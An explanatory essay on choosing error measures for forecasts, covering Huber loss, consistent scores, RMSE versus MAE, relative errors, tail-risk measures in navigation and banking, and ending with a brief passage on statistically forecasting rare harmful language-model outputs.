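Users rarely have a cost function ready, but they can often say which of two sets of errors they would prefer. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used such preferences to choose a score for its daily maximum temperature forecasts, as Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes. The Bureau had never told its forecasters whether to issue a mean, a median or something else. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the public tolerated errors of about 1°C and disliked errors of 4 or 5°C, but that a 9°C error hurt the Bureau's reputation little more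 than an 8°C error. The team wrote down two preferences:

- five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C
- errors of 9°C and 0°C are better than errors of 8°C and 4°C.

| Errors (°C) | Mean | Median | Mean squared | Mean Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four of 0 and one of 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| One of 9 and one of 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
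| One of 8 and one of 4 | 6 | 6 | 40 | 13.5 |

The mean and median both violate the first preference, and the mean squared error violates the second. The Bureau chose *Huber loss*, which satisfies both. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$S(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } e \le a \\ a e - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } e > a \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the absolute error and $a$, here 3°C, is the point where the curve straightens. The evidence for these preferences was thin, but anyone who disagrees with them can see exactly what to dispute.

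Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, proposes a more formal method for quantities such as the populations of towns. A decision-maker rates how acceptable various errors would be, from 0% to 100%, for places of various sizes. Subtracting each rating from 100 gives a loss, and a regression on logarithms then estimates $p$ and $q$ in

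$$\text{loss} = |\text{forecast} - \text{outcome}|^{p} \times \text{outcome}^{\,q}$$

Absolute error has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and percentage error has $p = 1$ and $q = -1$. Coleman expects most preferences to lie between these extremes. If a forecast is off by 500 people in a town of 1,000 and by 50,000 in a city of a million, absolute error treats the city's error as 100 times as bad as the town's, and percentage error treats it as a tenth as bad. With $q = -0.5$, it is about three times as bad. If decision-makers disagree, an analyst can try several loss functions. When all of them rank the models in the same order, the exact form does not matter.

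The harm an error does can also depend on its direction. Coleman's example is William Tell, for whom an arrow an inch above the apple is much better than one an inch below. Suppose each centimetre by which a flood forecast is too low does nine times as much harm as each centimetre by which it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly prevents 9 units of harm if the water comes in above it and adds 1 unit otherwise. This reduces the expected harm until the chance of higher water falls to 10%, so the best forecast is the 90th percentile of the possible levels. No summary of absolute errors can show how well a model forecasts that percentile, because absolute errors have no direction.

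### Which forecast a score rewards

Evaluators often use the same score to train or select a model, so it influences what the model forecasts. The rainfall example in the first section showed that squared error rewards forecasting the mean, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median. Gneiting generalises this. A *functional* is a number that summarises a distribution, such as its mean, median or 90th percentile. A scoring function is *consistent* for a functional if reporting that functional gives the lowest possible expected score, whatever the distribution of outcomes. It is *strictly consistent* if every other forecast has a higher expected score.

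For squared error, the proof takes one line. If the outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu$, a forecast of $x$ has an expected score of

$$E(x - Y)^2 = (x - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when $x = \mu$. Some functionals, such as expected shortfall (the average of a stated share of worst cases), have no strictly consistent scoring function.

A score can also reward forecasts that nobody wants. In the ViEWS competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict, measured on a logarithmic scale. One score added a penalty to the absolute error when a model forecast a clear rise and deaths clearly fell, or the reverse. No submitted model beat a constant forecast of "no change" under this score. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* explains that the penalty made it risky to forecast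 large changes, so the best forecast was often closer to zero than the mean or median. Most teams had trained their models on squared error. In the paper, a simple model based on the previous nine months of data beat "no change" at every lead time when its forecasts were adjusted to suit the score. Its average score was 0.363, against 0.374 for "no change" (lower is better). When the same model forecast its mean, it scored 0.382, worse than "no change".

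Hewamalage and colleagues describe a related problem in machine-learning papers. Some researchers train their own method on absolute error and all the others on squared error, then compare them by mean absolute error. This gives their method an advantage that may be unrelated to its design.

After choosing the functional, a forecaster still has to choose a score. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, point out that two scores can be consistent for the same functional yet rank real models differently. They recommend specifying both the functional and the score.

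### Ranking models by median error

Gneiting's theory assumes that the evaluator averages the penalties, so it does not cover the median absolute error. To find the best forecast for this measure, suppose a model must give the same forecast, $v$, for many cases that look identical. Its median error is the smallest distance $r$ for which half of the outcomes lie between $v - r$ and $v + r$. The model minimises $r$ by forecasting the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half of the probability. Elamir (2026), in *Exploring Multivariate Data Using Median Absolute Deviation Depth*, studies this midpoint and notes that it can differ from the median. According to *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*, statisticians have also proposed it as an estimate of the mode, the most common value.

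Daily rainfall is often roughly exponential, so suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 cm. The probability density is highest at zero and falls as the amount increases, so the shortest interval containing half the probability runs from 0 to the median, which is ln 2, or 0.693 cm. The interval's midpoint is 0.347 cm.

For a forecast of $x$, the mean absolute error is $x - 1 + 2e^{-x}$ and the mean squared error is $1 + (x-1)^2$. The median absolute error is the $r$ that solves

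$$e^{-(x-r)} - e^{-(x+r)} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sinh r = \tfrac{1}{4}e^{x}$$

which holds for any forecast of at least 0.347 cm.

| Forecast | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.347 (midpoint of shortest half) | **0.347** | 0.761 | 1.43 |
| 0.693 (median outcome) | 0.481 | **0.693** | 1.09 |
| 1 (mean outcome) | 0.636 | 0.736 | **1.00** |

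Each forecast is best on one measure. The forecast with the lowest median error is too low on 71% of days and predicts only about a third of the total rain.

A model selected on median error may also ignore the tail of the distribution. Suppose every rainfall above 1 cm became 100 times as large. The average would rise from 1 cm to about 74 cm, but the forecast with the lowest median error would still be 0.347 cm, with the same median error. The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error would not change either, because the median rainfall would be the same. However, its mean absolute error would rise from 0.69 cm to about 74 cm, so a model that could predict the heavy rain would have a much lower mean absolute error. That model might have no advantage on median error, since heavy rain falls on only 37% of days.

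With real models, the mean and median may still rank methods similarly. Islam and Mohammed calculated each method's error for each customer and test period, relative to a forecast that repeats the same month of the previous year. A neural network called DeepAR had the lowest mean of these scores, 0.806, and the second-lowest median. (DeepAR needs more history, so its scores cover about 10% fewer cases.) Google's TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest median, 0.519, and the third-lowest mean. The company's own method was near the bottom on both. The mean was roughly one and a half times the median for the leading methods, yet their ranking changed little. A gap between the two therefore need not affect the ranking much, and calculating both takes little extra work.

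### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

The mean absolute error and the RMSE both count large errors, but researchers have long argued over which to report. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call the RMSE "an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error". They used sets of four errors with a mean of 2 and an RMSE anywhere from 2 to 4. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an RMSE of 2, while errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 give 4. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* states the general relationship:

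$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}$$

For the errors 0, 0, 0 and 8, the mean squared error is 16, which is the square of the mean absolute error (4) plus the variance of the absolute errors (12). The RMSE therefore depends on both the average size of the errors and how much their sizes vary, and a reader who sees only the RMSE cannot separate the two.

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, reply that this shows only that the two measures differ. They defend the RMSE for errors that follow a normal distribution centred on zero, because it then estimates the standard deviation, which describes the whole distribution. In their simulations, the RMSE of 100 or more such errors was within 5% of the true value. They also say the RMSE is usually better at revealing differences between models because it gives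 more weight to large errors. They do not claim it is always superior, and they recommend reporting several measures.

The weak point of this defence is its assumption that errors are normally distributed. If errors are heavy-tailed, the RMSE no longer describes their distribution, and a few cases can determine the RMSE's value. Chai and Draxler suggest that discarding outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors might be justifiable, especially in small samples. For an operational model, however, those outliers may be the failures that matter most.

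Hodson tries to settle the dispute with probability theory, by asking which model makes the observed data most likely. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum e_i^2 \;-\; n\ln\sigma \;+\; \text{constant}$$

so the most likely model has the lowest RMSE. If the signed errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side of zero, the sum contains $|e_i|$ instead of $e_i^2$, and the most likely model has the lowest MAE. When the errors fit neither distribution, Hodson suggests improving the model, transforming the data, using robust methods or writing down a more realistic likelihood.

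This argument identifies the model that best explains the data, which may not be the one whose errors harm users least. Student's *t* distribution, one of the heavier-tailed options Hodson mentions, shows the difference. With two degrees of freedom, making a large error ten times larger adds only about 7 to its log-likelihood penalty, whereas a squared penalty becomes 100 times larger. A huge error is only weak evidence against a model under this distribution, which allows for a few such errors. If an error ten times as large does a user ten times the harm, that user needs a measure that increases in the same proportion.

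The case for robust summaries is that a few bad records should not decide which model wins. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared errors are optimal for normal data, but let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often work better in practice, because real observations usually include outliers. The *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the centre, is a more robust option. Analysts usually multiply it by 1.483 so that it equals the standard deviation for normal data. For signed errors centred on zero, the scaled value is 1.483 times the median absolute error.

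Hodson accepts that this measure is more robust than the MAE but says that it suits only roughly symmetric errors with some contamination. It also wastes information when the errors really are normal. A further objection is that a robust measure cannot distinguish a faulty record from a genuine failure. The GraphCast team had evidence that its tracker had caused many of the outliers, which justified using the median. Without such evidence, a robust summary may hide the model's worst failures. (Robust estimators of the *mean* are different, since they try to estimate the average cost from noisy data.)

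Meteorologists sometimes avoid the dispute by saying which errors they consider worse. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) uses the RMSE as its main score on the grounds that large temperature errors are worse than small ones. It also reports the 95th percentile of the absolute error to examine the extremes.

### Percentage and logarithmic errors

All the measures so far are in the units of the forecast. If outcomes range from 10 to 10 million, the largest ones dominate an average of absolute errors, so analysts often use relative errors instead. Gneiting cites three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of business respondents used *percentage error*, the absolute error divided by the outcome.

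Percentage error is larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate that is wrong by the same factor. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 200 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 50%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. Unless forecasts can be negative, the error is at most 100% for a forecast that is too low, but has no limit for one that is too high. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome reverses the bias, giving errors of 50% for the forecast of 200 and 100% for the forecast of 50.

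In Gneiting's asset-price simulation from the first section, these biases are large enough to make unskilled forecasts score better than skilled ones. The pessimist has a much lower average percentage error than the statistician. A forecast of 0.0000000001 every day does better than both, with an average error of 100%. Dividing the error by the forecast instead gives an optimist who always forecasts 5 a lower average error than the statistician, 0.87 compared with 0.97.

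Tiny outcomes inflate percentage errors too, as the previous section showed. Among the expert forecasts in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023), the largest average error for any expert was more than a million times the outcome. The paper's comparison uses only the 326 experts whose average error was below 200%.

The organisers of the M3 forecasting competition replaced percentage error with a "symmetric" version, which divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) argues that this favours large forecasts. With an outcome of 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 150 has an error of 40%. Whether this is a bias depends on whether forecasts are compared by their difference from the outcome or by their ratio to it. A forecast of 200 is wrong by a factor of two, as is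 a forecast of 50, and both have an error of 67%.

The *logarithmic error*, $|\ln(\text{forecast}/\text{outcome})|$, is the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given factor, and it has no upper limit in either direction. A factor of two gives 0.693, and a factor of ten gives 2.303. This measure suits decisions that depend on ratios. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who would call a forecast of two months to live reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months.

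The average squared logarithmic error is lowest when the forecast is the *geometric mean*, which is the exponential of the average logarithm and is lower than the ordinary mean. For lognormal outcomes with $\sigma = 1.5$, the mean is 3.1 times the geometric mean, so forecasts from a model trained to minimize this error would add up to about a third of the actual total. The average absolute logarithmic error is lowest at the median instead, which equals the geometric mean for lognormal outcomes.

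The best forecast of the exponential rainfall, with its mean of 1 cm, therefore depends heavily on the score.

| Score | Best forecast (cm) |
|---|---|
| Average percentage error (divided by outcome) | as close to 0 as possible |
| Median absolute error | 0.347 |
| Average squared logarithmic error | 0.561 |
| Average absolute error, with or without logarithms | 0.693 |
| Average squared error | 1 |
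| Average error divided by forecast | 1.678 |

A score can depend on ratios and still reward the mean. One example, which economists call QLIKE, is

$$S = \frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome. Compare a forecast of 5 for an outcome of 10 with a forecast of 900 for an outcome of 1,000. Squared error makes the second miss 400 times as bad as the first, while QLIKE makes the first about 53 times as bad as the second. Both scores are consistent for the mean. QLIKE is not symmetric, since it penalises a forecast of half the outcome more than a forecast of twice the outcome.

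Logarithms also fail when the outcome is zero. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), language models predicted how many students had completed academic programmes, and the true number was zero in 209 of 608 cases. The paper added one to every forecast and outcome before taking the logarithm of their ratio. This makes the error finite, but it also arbitrarily sets how small errors weigh against large ones. A forecast of 3 for an outcome of 0 then has the same error as a forecast of 2,999 for an outcome of 749. Hodson warns that replacing zeros with a small positive number may be satisfactory when zeros are rare, but breaks down as they become more common. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 0.001 and 1 is as large as the gap between 1 and 1,000.

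## Measuring large errors when a forecast affects safety

If a large forecast error can injure someone, the evaluator needs to know how often such errors occur and how large they get. The usual measures are the exceedance rate, a high percentile such as P95 or P99, expected shortfall and the maximum error. The choice of measure can change which model ranks as safest, just as the choice between mean and median can change which ranks as most accurate.

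### Comparing measures of the worst errors

Suppose three models each forecast the water depth over a harbour's sandbar 1,000 times, and ships keep a margin of 50 cm. Model C is off by 10 cm in 970 forecasts and by 60 cm in 30. Model D is off by 20 cm in 992 forecasts and by 300 cm in 8. Model E is off by 30 cm in 999 forecasts and by 200 cm in 1.

| Measure | Model C | Model D | Model E | Lowest |
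|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate at 50 cm | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | E |
| P95 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | C |
| P99 | 60 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | D |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 60 cm | 244 cm | 47 cm | E |
| Maximum error | 60 cm | 300 cm | 200 cm | C |

The exceedance rate suits a harbour master who knows the margin and regards any breach as about equally bad. It counts an error of 51 cm the same as one of 500 cm, so a developer can lower the rate by bringing 55 cm errors just inside the limit, even if the 300 cm errors get worse. A developer who picks the tolerance after seeing the errors can also lower the rate without changing the model. For example, raising the tolerance to 65 cm reduces Model C's rate from 3% to zero.

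Percentiles don't require a tolerance, so a published percentile can serve users with different needs. However, P99 does not show how large the worst 1% of errors are. Model D has the lowest P99 only because its eight bad misses make up less than 1% of its forecasts. With three more, its P99 would rise from 20 cm to 300 cm. A developer can exploit this by quoting the highest percentile that still looks good, so the evaluator should fix the percentile in advance or ask for several. A higher percentile gives some information about the errors beyond a lower one. For example, P99 is the median of the worst 2% of errors, which are those above P98.

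Expected shortfall averages the errors beyond the percentile, so it includes Model D's 300 cm errors. It is the better choice when harm grows with the size of the error. The average can still hide one very large error among smaller ones. Model E's expected shortfall is only 47 cm, the average of nine errors of 30 cm and one of 200 cm. The result also depends heavily on the share of forecasts included. Model D's expected shortfall drops from 244 cm over the worst 1% of forecasts to 65 cm over the worst 5%.

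The ratio of expected shortfall to the percentile where it starts roughly indicates how heavy the tail is. For the worst 1% of normal errors centred on zero, the ratio is 1.12. For Pareto errors with tail index $\alpha$, it is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which equals 1.5 when $\alpha = 3$ and rises to 3 when $\alpha = 1.5$. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the true expected shortfall is infinite.

The maximum error shows the worst failure so far, but not how often to expect a similar one. It also tends to grow with the number of tests. If $\alpha$ is 2, testing 100 times as many forecasts typically makes the maximum ten times as large. A developer can therefore get a lower maximum by testing less, and two models' maximum errors are comparable only if both models were tested on the same cases. The maximum is most useful when the test covers every input the model will ever receive, or when the aim is to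 find a failure to investigate.

### The 95th percentile in quantum chemistry

In *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, Pernot, Huang and Savin (2021) argue for reporting P95 instead of relying on the mean error. They compared two fast substitutes for a slow, accurate calculation of the energy that holds a molecule together. SLATM-L2 is a machine-learned model trained on 1,000 molecules and tested on another 6,211, and MP2 is an approximate quantum-chemistry method.

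| Measure (kcal/mol, except the last row) | SLATM-L2 | MP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| RMSE | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| P95 | 4.7 | 3.35 |
| Share of errors above 1 kcal/mol | 35% | 54% |

The learned model has a slightly lower mean error than MP2, but its P95 is 40% higher. Its errors exceed the tolerance less often than MP2's when the tolerance is below about 3 kcal/mol, and more often when it is above that.

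For normal errors centred on zero, P95 is 2.46 times the mean error, so either can be calculated from the other. This calculation works fairly well for MP2, giving a P95 of 3.2 kcal/mol, but for the learned model it gives only 3.1, far below the actual 4.7. The share of errors above P95 is always 5%, while the share above the mean error was between 20% and 45% in earlier datasets that Pernot and Savin had studied.

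Pernot and colleagues prefer P95 to P99 or the maximum because outliers affect it less in small datasets, and because thermochemists already report uncertainties at the 95% level. Those are good reasons for a chemist choosing between methods. But P95 doesn't measure how large the errors get in the worst one in 20 forecasts, and many safety decisions depend on errors much rarer than that.

### Errors in the dangerous direction

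A forecast error can cause a ship to run aground only if the water is shallower than forecast. Measures of absolute error also count harmless errors, where the water is deeper than forecast, so a safety evaluation should measure the dangerous errors separately as well.

*Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures overestimates in forecasts of how much data a satellite internet link can carry. A forecast that is too low wastes some capacity, while one that is too high leads the network to admit more sessions than the link can carry, so it has to drop some. The paper reports the share of forecasts that were too high, and the mean and 95th percentile of the overestimate, counting underestimates as zero in both.

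T3P had the lowest mean error of the forecasting methods, but its forecasts were too high 51% of the time. Xie and colleagues limited how often forecasts could be too high to 35% and trained models to forecast low percentiles of the future data rate. They then used separate calibration data to choose the percentile that gave the lowest mean error within the limit. They also tried the simpler remedy of multiplying T3P's forecasts by a constant below 1.

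| Average over three datasets (Mbps, except the first column) | Too high | Mean error | Mean overestimate | P95 of overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3P | 51% | 37.8 | 20.2 | 88.0 |
| T3P, scaled down | 35% | 41.0 | 12.4 | 69.6 |
| Chosen percentile | 35% | 40.4 | 11.7 | 65.8 |

Most of the benefit came from lowering the forecasts, since scaling T3P did almost as well as the new method. Lowering them also increased the mean underestimate (the mean error minus the mean overestimate in the table), from 17.6 Mbps for T3P to 28.6 Mbps for the chosen percentile. If the harm to the network is proportional to the size of the error, the change is worthwhile when a megabit of overestimate does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a megabit of underestimate.

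A model can score well on a one-sided measure without being accurate. For example, a model that always forecasts zero never overestimates. A one-sided measure should therefore be reported with a measure of errors in the other direction or of overall accuracy. Forecasts of a percentile should also be checked against how often they are too high. On one of the three datasets, the chosen model's forecasts of the 24th percentile should have been too high 24% of the time, but they were too high 35% of the time.

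### Satellite navigation: a bound on every error

Aviation authorities set separate requirements for satellite navigation's typical error and for the risk of a dangerous error. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requirements for EGNOS, the European system that corrects GPS signals and warns aircraft when not to use them.

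| Requirement | Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical error, 95% | 20 m | 4 to 6 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m | 10 to 35 m |
| Time to alert | 10 s | 6 s |
| Permitted integrity risk | 2 in 10 million approaches | 2 in 10 million approaches |

The *alert limit* is the largest tolerable error. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds this limit and the pilot receives no warning within the time to alert. It is an exceedance rate that counts only errors without a timely warning.

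The 95% requirement alone would allow far too many dangerous errors. If vertical errors were normal and only just met the 20 m requirement, about one in a million would exceed 50 m, which is five times the permitted risk. If the tail beyond 20 m instead followed a power law with $\alpha = 3$, P95 would still be 20 m, but about one in 300 errors would exceed 50 m.

An aircraft cannot know its own error, so its receiver calculates a *protection level*, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, explain the calculation. EGNOS broadcasts the uncertainty of its corrections for each satellite. The receiver adds the uncertainties from the atmosphere and its own equipment, and combines everything according to where the satellites are in the sky:

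$$\text{vertical protection level} = K\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the distance error for satellite $i$ and $s_i$ is the effect of that error on the aircraft's calculated height. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the receiver declares the service unavailable for that approach.

The factor $K$ comes from the permitted risk of 2 in 10 million. About half of that risk covers failures in the satellites and ground system, and nearly all of the rest, 1 in 10 million, covers ordinary noise in the vertical direction. Noise errors stay similar for about 360 seconds and an approach takes 150, so each approach counts as one independent chance of a bad error. A normal variable is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero once in 10 million times, so $K$ is 5.33. The designers were able to set a stricter allowance of one in a billion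 for sideways errors, which gives a $K$ of 6.0. If the square root in the formula comes to 6 m, the vertical protection level is 32 m and an APV-I approach can go ahead. If the square root comes to 10 m, the protection level is 53 m and the aircraft cannot use the service for that approach.

This calculation assumes that errors are normal with a mean of zero, even five standard deviations out. Roturier and colleagues acknowledge that the tails may be heavier, the mean may not be zero, and there may be too little data to tell. The standard remedy is *overbounding*, which replaces each error distribution with a normal one wide enough to cover its tail. If each satellite's error distribution is symmetric with a single peak, overbounding each one also overbounds the combined position error. ICAO's experts had hoped this would hold in general but could not guarantee it, so in 2000 they made each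 system's designer responsible for showing that the broadcast uncertainties meet the overall risk requirement.

One EGNOS service, which guides aircraft down to 200 feet, must also meet two limits further out in the tail. In normal conditions, the chance of a vertical error above 10 m must be below one in 10 million per approach. When part of the system has failed, the chance of a vertical error above 15 m must be below one in 100,000.

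A system could meet any integrity requirement by always reporting an enormous protection level, but then no aircraft could use it, so the requirements also set a minimum availability. The European Union commits to keeping EGNOS available for these approaches 99% of the time over most of its land area.

A forecasting model can use the same scheme by giving an error bound with each forecast and withholding the forecast when the bound is above the tolerance. Its evaluators would then report how often errors exceeded their bounds and how often the model withheld a forecast.

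### Banks and expected shortfall

Regulators use banks' forecasts of their possible investment losses to decide how much capital the banks must hold. For many years the standard measure was *value at risk*, a percentile of the possible losses. Ziegel (2013) explains in *Coherence and elicitability* that critics objected that it ignores the size of losses beyond the percentile, and that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, began to consider expected shortfall instead. The Committee has since replaced value at risk at the 99th percentile with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

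Replacing the 99th percentile with the 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference for normal losses with a mean of zero, because the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For Pareto losses, the expected shortfall is 26% higher than the 99th percentile if $\alpha$ is 2, and 63% higher if $\alpha$ is 1.5. A bank with heavy-tailed losses therefore has to hold more capital after the change.

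Percentiles of individual errors can also understate the risk when those errors are added. Suppose two forecasting models each have an error of 100 cm in 0.8% of cases and no error otherwise, and a third calculation adds their outputs. Each model's P99 is zero. If the errors are independent and in the same direction, the sum has a large error in 1.6% of cases, so its P99 is 100 cm. Someone who approved each model by its P99 would miss this. The expected shortfall of a sum, by contrast, never exceeds the total of the individual expected shortfalls. For the worst 1% of cases, it is 80 cm for each model and about 101 cm for the sum, which is below the total of 160 cm.

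The main objection to expected shortfall is that a few extreme observations can change it a lot. Ziegel cites a proof that measures in a broad class, including expected shortfall, cannot both be resistant to extreme observations and ensure that a combined risk never exceeds the sum of its parts. An evaluator who wants the size of the worst errors to count has to accept a less stable estimate.

### Scoring a forecast of expected shortfall

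The expected shortfall of a set of past errors is easy to calculate. It is harder to score a model's forecast of expected shortfall, such as a forecast of tomorrow's worst losses or of the likely size of the model's own worst errors. This is because expected shortfall has no strictly consistent scoring function of its own, as Gneiting proved.

Suppose, for example, that a model's error is always 10 cm in summer. In winter, it is 20 cm for one forecast in 20 and zero for the rest. The worst 10% of errors average 10 cm in each season. Over a full year with equally many forecasts in each season, the worst 10% average 12.5 cm, because they consist of the 20 cm errors (2.5% of all forecasts) and some of the 10 cm errors (7.5% of all forecasts).

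Suppose the expected value of some score were always lowest when the correct expected shortfall is reported. Reporting 10 cm would then have the lowest expected score in both summer and winter. It would also have the lowest for the year, because the year's expected score is the average of the two. But the correct expected shortfall for the year is 12.5 cm, so no such score exists. Percentiles do not have this problem, because if 10% of errors are above some value in each season, 10% are above it over the year.

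Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show that the problem disappears if the forecaster reports the percentile and the expected shortfall together. To see how, let $v$ be the reported percentile, $p$ the share of worst cases and $y$ the actual error, and calculate

$$z = v + \frac{\max(y - v,\, 0)}{p}$$

The average of $z$ is lowest when $v$ is the correct percentile, and that lowest average equals the expected shortfall. Once $v$ is known, expected shortfall is therefore an ordinary mean, which a score can reward. For positive errors, one suitable score for the pair is

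$$S = \frac{z}{e} + \ln e$$

where $e$ is the reported expected shortfall. For any $v$, the expected score is lowest when $e$ equals the average of $z$, and lowering that average lowers the score further, so the best report is the correct pair. In the example, the correct report for the year is a 90th percentile of 10 cm and an expected shortfall of 12.5 cm, which has an expected score of 3.53. Reporting 10 cm for both gives 3.55.

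Some tests avoid scoring expected shortfall directly. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) suggests checking the percentile first, then the average loss beyond it. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests several high percentiles at once, since their average approximates expected shortfall.

A tail forecast can be correct in the long run and still be of little use. A model that gives the same P99 every day passes a test of its exceedance rate if errors exceed it on 1% of days, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Fissler and colleagues simulated investment returns whose average changed daily. One forecasting method used each day's true average, and the other used the same distribution every day. Traditional tests would accept the second method because they check only whether a method's risk estimates are correct given the information it uses. When the two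 methods were compared over 250 days using the joint score, the first was significantly better in 87% of simulations.

### Testing only on extreme events

People often evaluate a forecast only after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its forecast had predicted the rush. Judging forecasts only on such days rewards a forecaster who always predicts a rush, because nobody checks the forecast on quiet days.

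*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and random noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

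| Forecaster | Mean error, all outcomes | Mean error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 | **0.018** |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** | 0.575 |

On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lowest error. Extreme outcomes are usually extreme partly because of noise that nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. This effect is stronger when outcomes are less predictable. When the noise is small enough, the perfect forecaster has the lowest error even on the extreme cases.

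P99 and expected shortfall avoid this problem when they cover all forecasts, because they then include the extremist's large errors on ordinary days. The problem arises when an evaluator chooses cases by their outcome. It is safe to choose them by the forecast or by conditions known beforehand, for example by looking at every day on which the model predicted a flood, or every day with a storm offshore.

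The satellite-internet study chose cases by outcome when it examined the 30% and 10% of periods with the lowest actual data rates. In these periods, its method's mean overestimate was 11.0% and 12.6% lower, respectively, than that of the competing methods. Choosing cases this way creates a bias, because lower forecasts nearly always look better when the outcome was low. All the methods compared had the same 35% limit over the full test, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

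The last column of the table shows how to emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. It requires each forecaster to give a full probability distribution instead of a single number. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* is

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each level $z$, it compares the forecast probability with what happened. The weight $w(z)$ is 1 for levels that matter, here those above 1.64, and 0 for the rest. Every day still counts. On an ordinary day, a forecaster who gave a high probability to extreme levels pays a penalty, which is why the extremist scores so badly.

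Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome would not work. For example, if floods occur on 5% of days and only flood days count, a forecaster gets the best score by predicting a flood with certainty every day.

Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but Gneiting's general formula for scoring percentiles allows one. The evaluator raises every forecast and outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then calculates the absolute error as usual. Forecasting the median still gives the lowest average error. In the simulation, the extremist's mean error on this measure would be almost 0.9, compared with about 0.02 for the other two.

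Threshold weighting also discards information. Two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score, and in the table the perfect and unconditional forecasters score almost the same. Lerch and colleagues found that, in most of their simulations, weighted scores were no better than unweighted ones at detecting the correct forecast. The weighted score is useful for showing how well a model forecasts extremes, but an evaluator should calculate the ordinary score as well.

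### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

Developers of AI language models might test a model on 1,000 prompts before it receives billions, so they have to forecast failures that may never appear in their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a method that uses a small test set to predict the worst case among many more prompts.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so each prompt has some probability $p$ of producing a given harmful response, even if none appears in testing. The method measures $p$ for every test prompt and converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fits a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest score expected among many more prompts. Extreme-value theory,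 the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.

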